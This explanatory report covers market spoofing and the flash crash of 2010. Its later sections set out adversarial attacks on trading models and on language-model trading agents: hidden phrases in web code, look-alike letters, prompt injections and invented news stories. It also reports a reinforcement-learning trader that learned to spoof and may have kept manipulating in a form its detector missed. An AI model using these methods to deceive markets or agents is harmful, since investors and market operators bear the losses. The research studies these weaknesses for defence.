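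Coscia and his company settled with the CFTC (2013) in the first case under Congress's 2010 ban on spoofing. They agreed to pay $2.8 million and stop trading for a year. Mondaq's *CFTC Finds Violation of Dodd-Frank's Spoofing Prohibitions* reports that half of the money was a fine and half was profit from the trading, and that the British regulator fined Coscia about $900,000 for similar trading on a London exchange. A jury later convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud. He was sentenced to 36 months in prison and lost his appeal, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

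Coscia's conviction establishes that he built a program to mislead the market, but it provides little evidence of how the traders who reacted to it made their decisions. Under US law, an order counts as a spoof only if the trader meant to cancel it before it traded, so prosecutors had to prove Coscia's intent and did not have to show how anyone else's algorithm worked. His program followed fixed rules, as its cancellation conditions show. The other traders may have used learned models, fixed rules or their own judgement.

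A spoofer can mislead an algorithm with orders entered by hand. In October 2015 the CFTC sued Igor Oystacher, a Chicago futures trader, and his firm, 3Red Trading. The agency alleged that on at least 51 days between December 2011 and January 2014 he manually entered large orders, cancelled them and almost immediately traded in the opposite direction. The alleged victims included firms that trade by algorithm. The case ended in December 2016 with a $2.5 million penalty. There was no trial, so no verdict established what he had gained or how the victims' systems had interpreted his orders.

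### Why a spoof order resembles an adversarial example

A spoof order, like an adversarial example, is a change to a model's input meant to produce a wrong output. It changes the data a price-prediction model receives, but not the company's value or the number of people who want its shares. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) describes spoof orders as simple adversarial examples made by hand.

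The comparison with adversarial examples has a weakness, because those involve only slight changes, while spoof orders are often large. In the worked example, the false order is twice as large as all the genuine orders together, so a careful human might also expect the price to fall soon. To show that a learned model is brittle, researchers need to fool it with orders too small to matter to a sensible trader. *Adversarial trading* (2021) suggests that traders could use machine-learning methods to find such orders, and reports that they harmed some participants in a simulated market.

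### Small orders that fooled prediction models

Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a basic neural network and an LSTM (a type of network designed for sequences) on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. All three types are small and old by current standards. Each model used a minute of data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later.

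The models did not see the whole order book. They saw one number for each hundredth of a second, the average price of all waiting orders weighted by size:

weighted average = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares

An attacker can change the average price of the shares waiting to be sold without trading. If 1,000 shares are waiting at an average of $9.00, an order to sell 100 more at $9.05 raises the average to about $9.005.

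The researchers first assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model and could see the whole minute of market data in advance. As in the optimised attack on film ratings, a program used the model's gradient to calculate which extra orders would do the most damage. For comparison, the researchers added random orders worth more than $2 million. The results for Ford were as follows.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with random orders | Accuracy with calculated orders | Average value of calculated orders |
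|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Basic neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |

The calculated orders that fooled the models made up no more than about 0.4% of the shares in the order book. The models handled much larger random orders, so this is good evidence that they were brittle. The basic neural network was usually more accurate than the linear classifier but also easier to fool.

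Real attackers can't see the future, so the researchers also calculated fixed sequences of orders that would work at many different times. They designed each sequence using one model and then tested it on the others. A sequence designed on the basic neural network fooled the LSTM in about 40% of the cases where it would otherwise have given a correct answer other than the one the attacker wanted. The orders amounted to 0.8% of the order book. Some of the attacks placed most of their orders far from the best price, as spoofers do, although nobody had programmed them to.

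The effect on a trading firm is hard to judge because the researchers did not measure trading losses, and the models were only slightly better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The researchers added the false orders to historical data, so no other trader could react to them. They did not test any defences. They found Nvidia much harder to attack than Ford. Nvidia's shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so an attacker could not make such small adjustments.

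In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) altered the prices that a trading algorithm receives. Their attacker either intercepts the data on its way from the broker or controls the broker. Intercepting the data is an intrusion rather than gaming, but the experiment tests how sensitive a learned model is to small errors in its input.

Researchers trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute prices of large US companies from 2017 and 2018. The networks predicted whether a price would rise or fall over the next five minutes and were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers then attacked the networks by adding the same small pattern to every stretch of data, which changed prices by an average of 0.02%, or about 27 cents on a share worth $1,100. Under attack, the networks predicted a rise an average of more than 92% of the time. Prices really did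 rise in half of the test cases, so the 92% figure overstates the damage. In a related test, the attack changed around 40% of predictions, compared with about 16% for random changes of the same size.

A pattern designed for one network worked almost as well on the other two. It was less effective during a week in February 2018 when the market fell sharply.

Nehemya and colleagues then tried several defences, unrealistically assuming that the defender knew the exact pattern. A simple detector failed to find the altered data, and a neural network found more of it but raised many false alarms. Retraining the prediction models on data that included 40% altered examples cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but it also cut the models' accuracy on genuine data from almost 70% to just under 60%. Comparing prices from several brokers would expose the attack, although the extra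 data costs money and genuine feeds sometimes differ. That comparison would not stop a spoofer, whose orders are really in the book and appear in every feed.

### Programs that learn to spoof

A learned system can also be the attacker. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring the highest reward. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used this approach to study what encourages traders to spoof. Their program could choose to spoof, and it learned when spoofing was profitable.

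In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a program to trade in a simulated market with about a thousand other programs, ten of which used the order book to predict prices. The program could take only ordinary actions: buying, selling, placing an order slightly below the current price, cancelling orders and waiting. Its reward was its profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Byrd did nothing to encourage spoofing, but the program learned to place large buy orders, wait for the price to rise, sell its shares and cancel the orders.

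The program earned an average of about $121,000 per simulated day with false orders of 1,500 shares. A version that could not leave orders waiting or cancel them earned about $400. Most of the spoofing profit came from the ten programs that watched the order book.

Byrd also trained a neural network to detect spoofing and used it to make spoofing less rewarding or less likely. The trading program's average spoofing score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.755 to between 0.04 and 0.07. The program still made $20,000 to $22,000 a day, and Byrd concluded that it had learned to profit without spoofing. But the order-book traders still lost about $85,000 on average, compared with less than $2,000 when their opponent could not spoof. Some of the manipulation may therefore have continued in a form that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that his method can only discourage behaviour the detector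 recognises.

In these simulations the attacker was a learned system, but the order-book traders followed fixed strategies, so their losses are not evidence that learned traders are vulnerable to manipulation. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, attacked learned traders. They trained two standard trading programs and obtained a third from a commercial partner, then used another program that placed orders in the same simulated market to make them trade badly.

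The attack reduced profits by 139% for the simplest victim program, 94% for the more advanced one and 86% for the commercial one. (A reduction of more than 100% means a loss.) The attacker did not know the victims' code or training, but it saw their inputs and decisions. Ataiefard and Hemmati say that many trading platforms make such decisions public, but Byrd points out that public market data is anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell which orders come from the same trader.

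### What makes these attacks difficult

Another trader may accept a spoofer's false order before she cancels it. If someone accepts the false order for 1,200 shares in the worked example, the spoofer has to deliver shares she may not own, and a sudden price rise could cost her far more than the 40 kroner she hoped to make. This is presumably why Coscia's program cancelled its large orders when someone began to accept one. Byrd's spoofing program had rare but catastrophic losses, which he suspects happened when other traders accepted its false orders.

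Random price movements are another obstacle. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market with a weakness like Timber Hill's. A purchase of *v* shares raises the price permanently by

θ × v^δ

and a sale lowers it by the same amount. The researchers set δ at 0.1, so buying ten shares at once raises the price by about 1.26 θ, but buying them one at a time raises it by 10 θ. (Timber Hill's program was close to the extreme case in which δ is 0 and every trade has the same effect.) A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and sell in a few large trades, as long as the extra cost of each trade is low enough.

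One program learned by trial and error to exploit this market. A more conventional method was given the market's formula but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of trading data. The conventional method did better when there was little random price movement. When there was a moderate amount, the learning program did better and still made a profit. When there was a lot, neither found a profitable strategy, even though the weakness was still there. The market was a fixed formula, so the experiment tested how easily an attacker can find a weakness, not whether learned trading algorithms have one.

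Trading firms keep their models secret, so real attackers also have to work without seeing them. Larsen and Veiby learned how the program behaved by watching its reactions, but a model that uses many signals, or changes often, would take more trades to work out. In experiments by Goldblum and colleagues and by Nehemya and colleagues, attacks designed on one model also worked on others. However, the models in each experiment used the same kind of input, and Nehemya and colleagues think this is probably why their attack transferred so well. A firm that prepares its data differently might be harder to fool.

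The same secrecy limits what researchers can learn. Ataiefard and Hemmati came closest to testing a real firm's system, but they too ran it in a simulator.

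## Did manipulation cause the flash crash of May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in a few minutes and recovered most of them almost as quickly. US regulators first traced the crash to one investment firm's automated sale. Five years later they also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had been spoofing the market that day. Sarao admitted that his orders contributed to a severe imbalance between sellers and buyers, but nobody has shown that his trading was necessary for the crash.

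### The fall and the recovery

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets. The two agencies themselves expressed no view on the report. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at the time.

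Investors were already nervous before the crash. By 2 p.m., the Dow was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, amid worries about Greece's finances and the British election, according to Senate testimony by the SEC's head, Mary Schapiro (2010). Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) put the Dow's loss at 3.9% by 2:40 and 9.2% at its lowest point, so more than a third of the day's fall came before the crash. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had also dropped, from $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

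At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The joint report did not name the seller, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The waiting buy orders covered only about 48,000 contracts at $55,000 per contract, so completing the sale required new buyers.

The table follows the joint report's timeline, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length. All times are Eastern.

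| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7% while fast traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

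The pause was an automatic safeguard designed to stop a chain of sell orders from moving the price by more than six index points. By then Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

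### How automated selling fed on itself

Waddell & Reed's program was designed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a seller who follows volume can normally sell without moving the price much. On 6 May the rule failed because the extra volume came from traders who did not want to keep the contracts.

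If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800, or 9% of that volume, in the next. If the firms that buy those contracts quickly resell them to one another and push the volume up to 60,000, the program's target rises to 5,400, even though no new buyers have arrived. The larger sale leaves the firms with more contracts to resell, and the volume rises again. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Albert Kyle, 2014) describes how rising volume sped up the sale in this way.

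High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold positions only briefly, supplied much of this volume. The joint report calls their trading a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they accounted for about 49% of all trading but increased their combined holdings by only about 200 contracts.

Other firms stopped buying or asked for much lower prices. *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, an essay by Chris Clearfield and James Weatherall in Nautilus, suggests that firms with similar algorithms reacted to the growing risk in the same way, pushing the price in the same direction. After the pause, firms switched their trading systems back on and began to see the low prices as a chance to buy.

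Waddell & Reed disputed that its sale was disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said it had sold 75,000 of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, about 1%, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. But a share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of the effect of selling 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, when few buyers were left and much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

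### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each one traded and how large a position it built up, and classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up about 29% of trading volume on the day of the crash.

They were too small to stop the fall. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while investors who were reducing their holdings during the decline sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of those 34,000 went to traders who were probably selling shares while they bought the futures, which would have spread the fall to the stock market.

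The relationship between the fast traders' buying and selling and price changes did not differ significantly between the fall and the previous three days. Even on those calmer days, they often sold just before the price dropped. They made 34% of all sales that immediately filled waiting buy orders, but 55% of those that used up the last buy orders at a price. The same behaviour may do far more damage when few buy orders are left. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

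The study cannot settle whether spoofing played a part, because its data exclude orders that never traded, including nearly all of Sarao's large sell orders.

### Sarao's layering program

Sarao was the only trader and employee of his company, Nav Sarao Futures. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), he started to automate his spoofing in June 2009, when he asked for help adding a "cancel if close function" to ordinary trading software, which would cancel an order if the market price came near it. He also wanted the software to cancel an order if too few other orders stood between it and the market, or as soon as anyone accepted even a small part of it.

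By November 2009 he had a program that kept sell orders three, four, five and six price levels above the best offer. All four levels were among the ten that other traders could see.

On 4 May 2010, for example, the lowest asking price was 1,172.50 index points when Sarao's program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at 1,173.25, 1,173.50, 1,173.75 and 1,174.00. Over the next 12 minutes, the program changed each order 152 times to keep it away from the moving market price. It then cancelled all four without selling any contracts. Sarao ran the program 31 times that day.

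He made his money from other trades. While the program was on, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After switching it off, he bought contracts and sold them as the price recovered. His profit on 4 May was $876,823.

On the day of the crash, he first used the program for six minutes from 10:20 a.m. Eastern time, then ran it again from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. (The complaint uses Chicago time, an hour earlier.) During the second session, the program maintained five sell orders for a total of 3,000 contracts, and at about 2:13 a sixth brought the total to 3,600. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. By the time the program cancelled them, they almost equalled all the visible buy orders.

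Sarao also placed 135 large sell orders by hand between 1:33 and 2:45, each for 188 or 289 contracts, and cancelled all but three without a trade. On the days the CFTC examined, he usually cancelled such orders within two seconds.

### The plea and the penalties

British police arrested Sarao at his London home on 21 April 2015, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had earned more than $40 million from E-mini trading since April 2010 and had used the layering program on at least 442 days.

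In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. About a week later, the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) announced a consent order, a settlement with the force of a court order. It required him to give up about $12.9 million in gains and pay a penalty of exactly twice that, about $25.7 million, and it banned him from trading for life. The gains he gave up were less than a third of the alleged $40 million, so the authorities apparently did not treat all his profits as the result of manipulation.

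In January 2020 a federal judge in Chicago sentenced Sarao to the four months he had already served in a British jail and a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no further prison time because he had helped them extensively.

### Did his orders lead to the crash?

For Sarao's spoofing to have caused the crash, all of the following would have to be true:

1. His orders made the market look heavily weighted towards selling.
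2. Other traders reacted to orders that far from the best price.
3. Their reactions drove the price down or drove buyers away.
4. Without this effect, the market would have absorbed Waddell & Reed's sale.

Few dispute that the order book was imbalanced. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the visible order book and found that buy and sell orders were fairly balanced at the four levels nearest the market price, but that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders from the fifth level to the tenth. This pattern is consistent with Sarao's layering.

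The main disagreement is over whether anyone reacted to Sarao's orders. The CFTC alleged that many traders, including automated ones, act on the imbalance. It submitted a declaration by Terry Hendershott, a finance professor. According to Aldrich and colleagues, he linked imbalances at these distant price levels to later price changes and suggested that Sarao's orders may have been partly responsible for the crash.

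Aldrich and colleagues tested the link on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. They compared the difference between sell and buy orders with the price change over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at levels four to seven, the usual size of Sarao's layering, was followed by an average fall of no more than 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash. When they left out 6 May, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Their estimate for the order book as a whole was similar in size to Hendershott's, but they could not rule out chance.

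If Sarao's layering had lowered the E-mini's price by 0.0135 basis points in every five-second interval from 12:17 to 2:40, the total fall would have been about 23 basis points, or 0.23%. The E-mini fell 3.61% over that period. By this rough calculation, the layering could explain a small part of the afternoon's decline but not the crash.

However, an average over 34 days may not apply to a market that is running out of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot disprove that some algorithms monitored distant price levels and stopped trading because of what was there. Sarao's persistence also suggests that his orders usually had some effect, although he might have made money from his other trades anyway. The researchers do not deny that he sometimes distorted prices.

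The timing of the crash fits poorly with the CFTC's theory. Sarao's layering program cancelled its orders at 2:40, and the steepest part of the fall began about a minute later. By the CFTC's own account, the price typically recovered when he switched the program off, but on 6 May it collapsed. However, the order imbalance may already have driven away too many buyers for the price to recover. Sarao also kept placing large orders by hand until 2:45, so he had not left the market when the crash began.

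If layering alone could crash the market, it should have done so more than once in 442 days. Aldrich and colleagues note that prices moved nowhere near as much on any of the other days on which the government alleged spoofing. This is good evidence that spoofing was not enough by itself, but it might still have mattered when combined with a nervous market and a huge automated sale. The same argument would apply to Waddell & Reed's sale, if the firm is right that markets normally absorb sales like it.

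Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation with no spoofer to show that a crash was possible without Sarao. Fast traders sold whenever the price had dropped two steps in quick succession, and everyone else traded at random. When the fast traders took half of the turns, the price moved by at least 5% within about a minute in 53% of runs. Extra selling pressure like Waddell & Reed's increased this to 68%. When the fast traders took only a fifth of the turns, crashes were rare with or without the extra selling. These results depend on the rule the researchers gave the fast traders, so they show that the joint report's explanation is plausible but not that it is complete.

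### What Sarao admitted

In the consent order, Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book and created artificial prices on several days, including 6 May. The order also cites the regulators' preliminary findings that the imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of buyers, and that this loss, together with other events, contributed directly to the crash.

This makes Sarao a contributor to one of the conditions behind the crash, which is a weaker claim than saying that he triggered it or that it would not have happened without him. Like Coscia's conviction, his admission is strong evidence of what the spoofer did and intended, but not of how other firms' programs reacted. Because Sarao settled, no court tested the causal argument at a trial.

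Aldrich and colleagues argue that, even if the crash depended on Sarao, he could not have foreseen it. This mattered for his punishment, because US sentencing guidelines for wire fraud count only financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable. They also worry about the lesson for regulators. Prosecuting spoofers should make another crash less likely if spoofing caused this one, but otherwise the market could remain just as fragile even with no spoofers left.

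### Late price reports

Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible cause that involved no manipulation. Starting at about 2:42:45, some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public price feed late. For about three and a half minutes nothing marked them as old, so the feed jumped between current and outdated prices. On 6 May the highest and lowest reported prices differed by more than 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals. No other day in the sample had more than one such interval.

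Trading algorithms that relied on the feed may have stopped buying because they could not determine which price was right. The E-mini began to recover about 15 seconds after its trading pause ended, when the late reports also stopped for a few seconds. However, the delays may have been only a result of the frantic trading, and the researchers did not claim to know which explanation was correct.

### Were the algorithms learned?

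Two of the programs involved ran on fixed rules. The joint report gives the rule that Waddell & Reed's program followed, and Sarao's emails set out the conditions under which his program moved and cancelled orders. Much less is known about the high-frequency traders' programs. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the specifications of the algorithms active that day. The high-frequency traders' steady behaviour during the fall is consistent with programs that ran on fixed rules and with programs that did not.

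The crash is therefore weak evidence about how brittle learned systems are. Waddell & Reed's program failed because its designers treated volume as a measure of how many contracts the market could absorb. As with Timber Hill's program, a version trained on past data might have avoided the mistake or learned it.

A program that stops trading when its inputs look strange is not necessarily brittle, because stopping can protect the firm that owns it. But the price may collapse when many firms stop at once. To find out whether Sarao's orders misled the other programs, investigators would need the firms' code and records from that afternoon, so they could run each program with and without his orders in the data.

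## What happens when trading systems act on false news?

Some trading algorithms read news as well as prices, so a manipulator can mislead them with a false story instead of false orders. False news has moved real markets several times, but it is rarely clear how much of the trading came from software. Experiments on language models show more directly how an invented article changes a program's decisions.

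### From a headline to an order

The simplest news-reading program counts words. A programmer lists good words such as "profit" and bad ones such as "explosion", and the program sells when the bad words outnumber the good by a set margin. Because the rule is fixed, anyone who guesses the list can trigger a sale.

A language model processes the whole sentence instead. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) used GPT-4 to score company headlines. Its scores matched the market's first reaction about 90% of the time, though that reaction came too early to trade on. The scores also predicted the slower price moves that followed, especially for small companies and bad news. Villota, an economist at the Spanish research centre CEMFI, uses a language model to sort news by the type, size and direction of its effect on a company, then trades on the result.

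Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a complete trading system around such a model. It works in five steps:

1. A language model matches each headline to a company.
2. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, gives the headline a score from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news).
3. The system averages the day's scores for each company, then averages the last seven days.
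4. It combines the result with a second neural network's forecast of the next day's price.
5. If the combined score is above a threshold, it buys the next morning. If the score is far enough below zero, it bets on a fall.

The formula for the fourth step is

combined score = w_p × predicted price change + w_n × average news score

where the two weights add up to 1. Suppose w_p is 0.9, w_n is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05. With a predicted rise of 1% and an average news score of 0.5, the combined score is 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059, and the system buys. If false headlines lower one day's score from 0.5 to −0.9, the seven-day average falls to 0.3 and the combined score to 0.039, so the system does not buy. The false score stays in the average for a week.

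A trading agent leaves more of the decision to the language model. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested one in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. The agent receives recent prices, technical indicators and news in a single request, and replies with an instruction to buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. Both designs contain learned models, unlike the word counter.

### False news in real markets

The best-known cases differ widely in motive and effect.

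| Event | Price move | Duration | Apparent motive | Known trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Craig's false tweets, January 2013 | Two stocks fell 28% and 16% | Hours at most | Profit | Almost none |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, April 2013 | The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion | Minutes | Political | None |
| False takeover offer for Avon, May 2015 | Avon's shares rose 20% | Hours at most | Profit | Some, which the SEC froze |
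| Fake photo of an explosion near the Pentagon, May 2023 | The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% | Minutes | Unknown | None |
| Mistaken report of a tariff pause, April 2025 | The S&P 500 went from a loss to a gain of more than 3% | Less than an hour | None | None |

The Associated Press tweet is the most frequently cited evidence that algorithms trade on false news. Hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the agency's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House. The market lost an estimated $136 billion (a figure Wang and Saxena quote) within three minutes. That speed is consistent with automated selling, but a person can also read a tweet and sell within seconds. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part.

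James Craig, a Scottish trader, allegedly opened Twitter accounts that resembled those of two well-known research firms and used them to post false claims about two companies. The SEC charged him in November 2015 and said he had traded both stocks with little success. Its case was about what he posted and did not depend on whether people or programs sold the shares.

The false offer for Avon, a cosmetics company, appeared on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites it as an example of how anyone can get a false story into a news archive. Software can read an EDGAR filing as soon as it appears, so automated buying is plausible, but the price rise does not show whether software or people bought the shares. The paper also cites a fake September 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency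 litecoin. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

The Pentagon photo was probably AI-generated, and local officials quickly denied there had been an explosion. A program that reads only text would have reacted to the captions, so the quality of the image may have had little effect on it.

The evidence of human involvement is clearer in the tariff case. On 7 April 2025, posts on X claimed that one of President Trump's advisers had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The business channel CNBC repeated the claim on air, where traders could hear it. The White House denied it, and prices fell back. The claim seems to have come from a misunderstood interview, which would make it an error rather than gaming.

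A manipulator can profit from false news without fooling any software. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about Farmland Partners, an American landowner. The report's creators had taken short positions before it came out. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later. If she sells 1,000 shares at $10 and a false report lowers the price to $8, she makes $2,000 before costs, whether people or software reacted to the report by selling.

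### Headlines with invisible changes

A researcher can test whether software is at fault by changing a headline in a way that people can't see. Rizvani and colleagues did this in two ways. They replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, and they added a phrase about losses and layoffs in web code that browsers don't display.

Researchers ran their trading system on news and prices for ten large US companies from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. With unaltered headlines it made 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only prices. They then reran the 14 months once for each combination of company and day with news, altering only that company's headlines on that day.

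The Cyrillic letters stopped the system from matching 99% of the altered headlines to the right company and reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The hidden phrase reduced it by an average of 3.2 points. The attack on the worst day reduced the return by 17.7 points, but some attacks raised it, one by 4.6 points.

The system ignores headlines it can't match to a company, so the first attack has the same effect as deleting a day's news about one stock. A fault in the news feed could do the same. The large average loss suggests that this system was sensitive to small disturbances in general, because one changed trade alters how much money is available for the next.

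The model's misreading of the hidden phrase is evidence that it is brittle, since the headline looks the same to a human reader. But part of the weakness comes from ordinary software that passes web code to the model without cleaning it. A small program that converted the Cyrillic letters back stopped the first attack every time, but an attacker could use other look-alike characters, such as a vertical bar for a lower-case L. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, was the most resistant of the ten models tested. The Cyrillic letters changed its system's final return by an average of 0.5 points.

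The attacker also needs control of the headline, and could be a dishonest editor with access to it or an intruder who hacks the news feed.

In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, researchers tried a similar idea on three older academic models that predict share prices from tweets. The attack reduced a simulated $10,000 portfolio to $3,800, compared with $7,000 without the attack. The researchers thought traders probably did not use these models directly.

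### Invented news and trading agents

An attacker can mislead a trading agent with a false news story that contains no hidden text. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post on public channels that the agent reads. They distinguish control-plane attacks, which are prompt injections such as a command to ignore earlier rules, from data-plane attacks. Data-plane attacks supply false evidence, such as a report that a company's chief executive has been arrested, without trying to change the agent's instructions.

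The researchers' main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, and followed price trends in 15 US stocks. They recorded its decision on each stock without false news, then added an invented news item and counted the attack as a success if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. The study covered roughly 10,000 decisions. Invented news succeeded 62% of the time, and control-plane attacks succeeded 14% of the time. When the researchers repeated the request 150 times with no added text, the decision never changed.

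Two invented reports of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. One said the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated. Placing an invented report among 240 other headlines did not help the agent, although none of them contradicted it.

A fake panel of technical indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent's original decision was to hold, but only 12% when it was to buy, presumably because the real indicators already favoured buying. The agent also mostly ignored stories that named a different company, which changed its decision only 7% of the time.

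Other models were also vulnerable. In the main tests, the researchers had labelled the false item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored labelled items completely, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same stories appeared as ordinary headlines. The other three models changed theirs 60% to 72% of the time. The comparison used the 12 stories that had worked best on the main agent, so the figures are not typical of invented news in general.

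An attacker who controls what the agent buys does not necessarily make it lose money, because the attacker does not control what happens to the price afterwards. Wang and Saxena ran the agent over two months of past prices for six stocks, with $10,000 and the ability to borrow another $10,000. A steady supply of false good news left it an average of $1,309 better off, mainly because one of the stocks rose sharply. False bad news left it $309 worse off.

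*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured returns over one month, using about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100. An agent that chose its own tools made 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news. It also took larger risks with either kind of news, at one point putting nearly 80% of its money into a single stock.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.8% with fake news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but elsewhere they give its normal return as 0.9%. If both figures are right, the agent did much better with fake news, which suggests that a month is too short to separate the effect of the attack from luck. The simulation also left out trading fees.

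### Forecasting systems that search for news

In most of these tests, the model received the false story automatically. Zhang and Stadie also tested whether forecasting systems would find it. These systems search for news and predict an event or a price, but do not trade. The attacker knows the question and publishes one false article before the forecast.

The researchers wrote false articles for 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the false article came first among the five passages a model read, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had contradicted it. About 17% of the stock forecasts also reversed when the models were run again without the article, so some of the changes were random.

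An extra article might change a forecast simply because it is new. To check this, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position as the false one. The genuine article changed 22% of the decisions on stocks, compared with 64% for the false one.

A simple system that searched once found the false article in only 17% of runs. The researchers also rebuilt two advanced systems from published descriptions, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater and a system from xAI. These run many searches for each question and found the article in about 90% of runs. The extra searches made them more likely to find the article, but also gave them more genuine news to weigh against it. With the false article available, 33% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing stock forecasts reversed, the same share as for the simple system, as did 41% of the xAI system's. Most of the simple system's reversals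 were random, whereas the article caused most of the AIA Forecaster's.

An operator might not notice the attack from average accuracy, which was 48% on the stock questions without false articles and 52% with them. The average changed little because the forecaster mostly repeated the attacker's guesses, which were right about half the time. When the attacker guessed the wrong direction, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when the attacker guessed the right one, it rose from 46% to 86%.

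### Why the text alone does not expose a false report

A false report of an arrest can use exactly the same words as a true one. Both may name federal investigators, carry the word "breaking" and describe a halt in trading. When Wang and Saxena kept the claim in their false report but removed either the source or the signs of urgency, its success rate fell from 100% to 0% in a small test of five runs on one stock. A filter that blocked reports with such details would therefore stop the attack, but it would also block urgent true reports.

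The agent's response is only partly a sign of brittleness, because it is sensible to give less weight to a claim without a source. Ignoring an arrest because the report lacks the word "breaking" is harder to defend.

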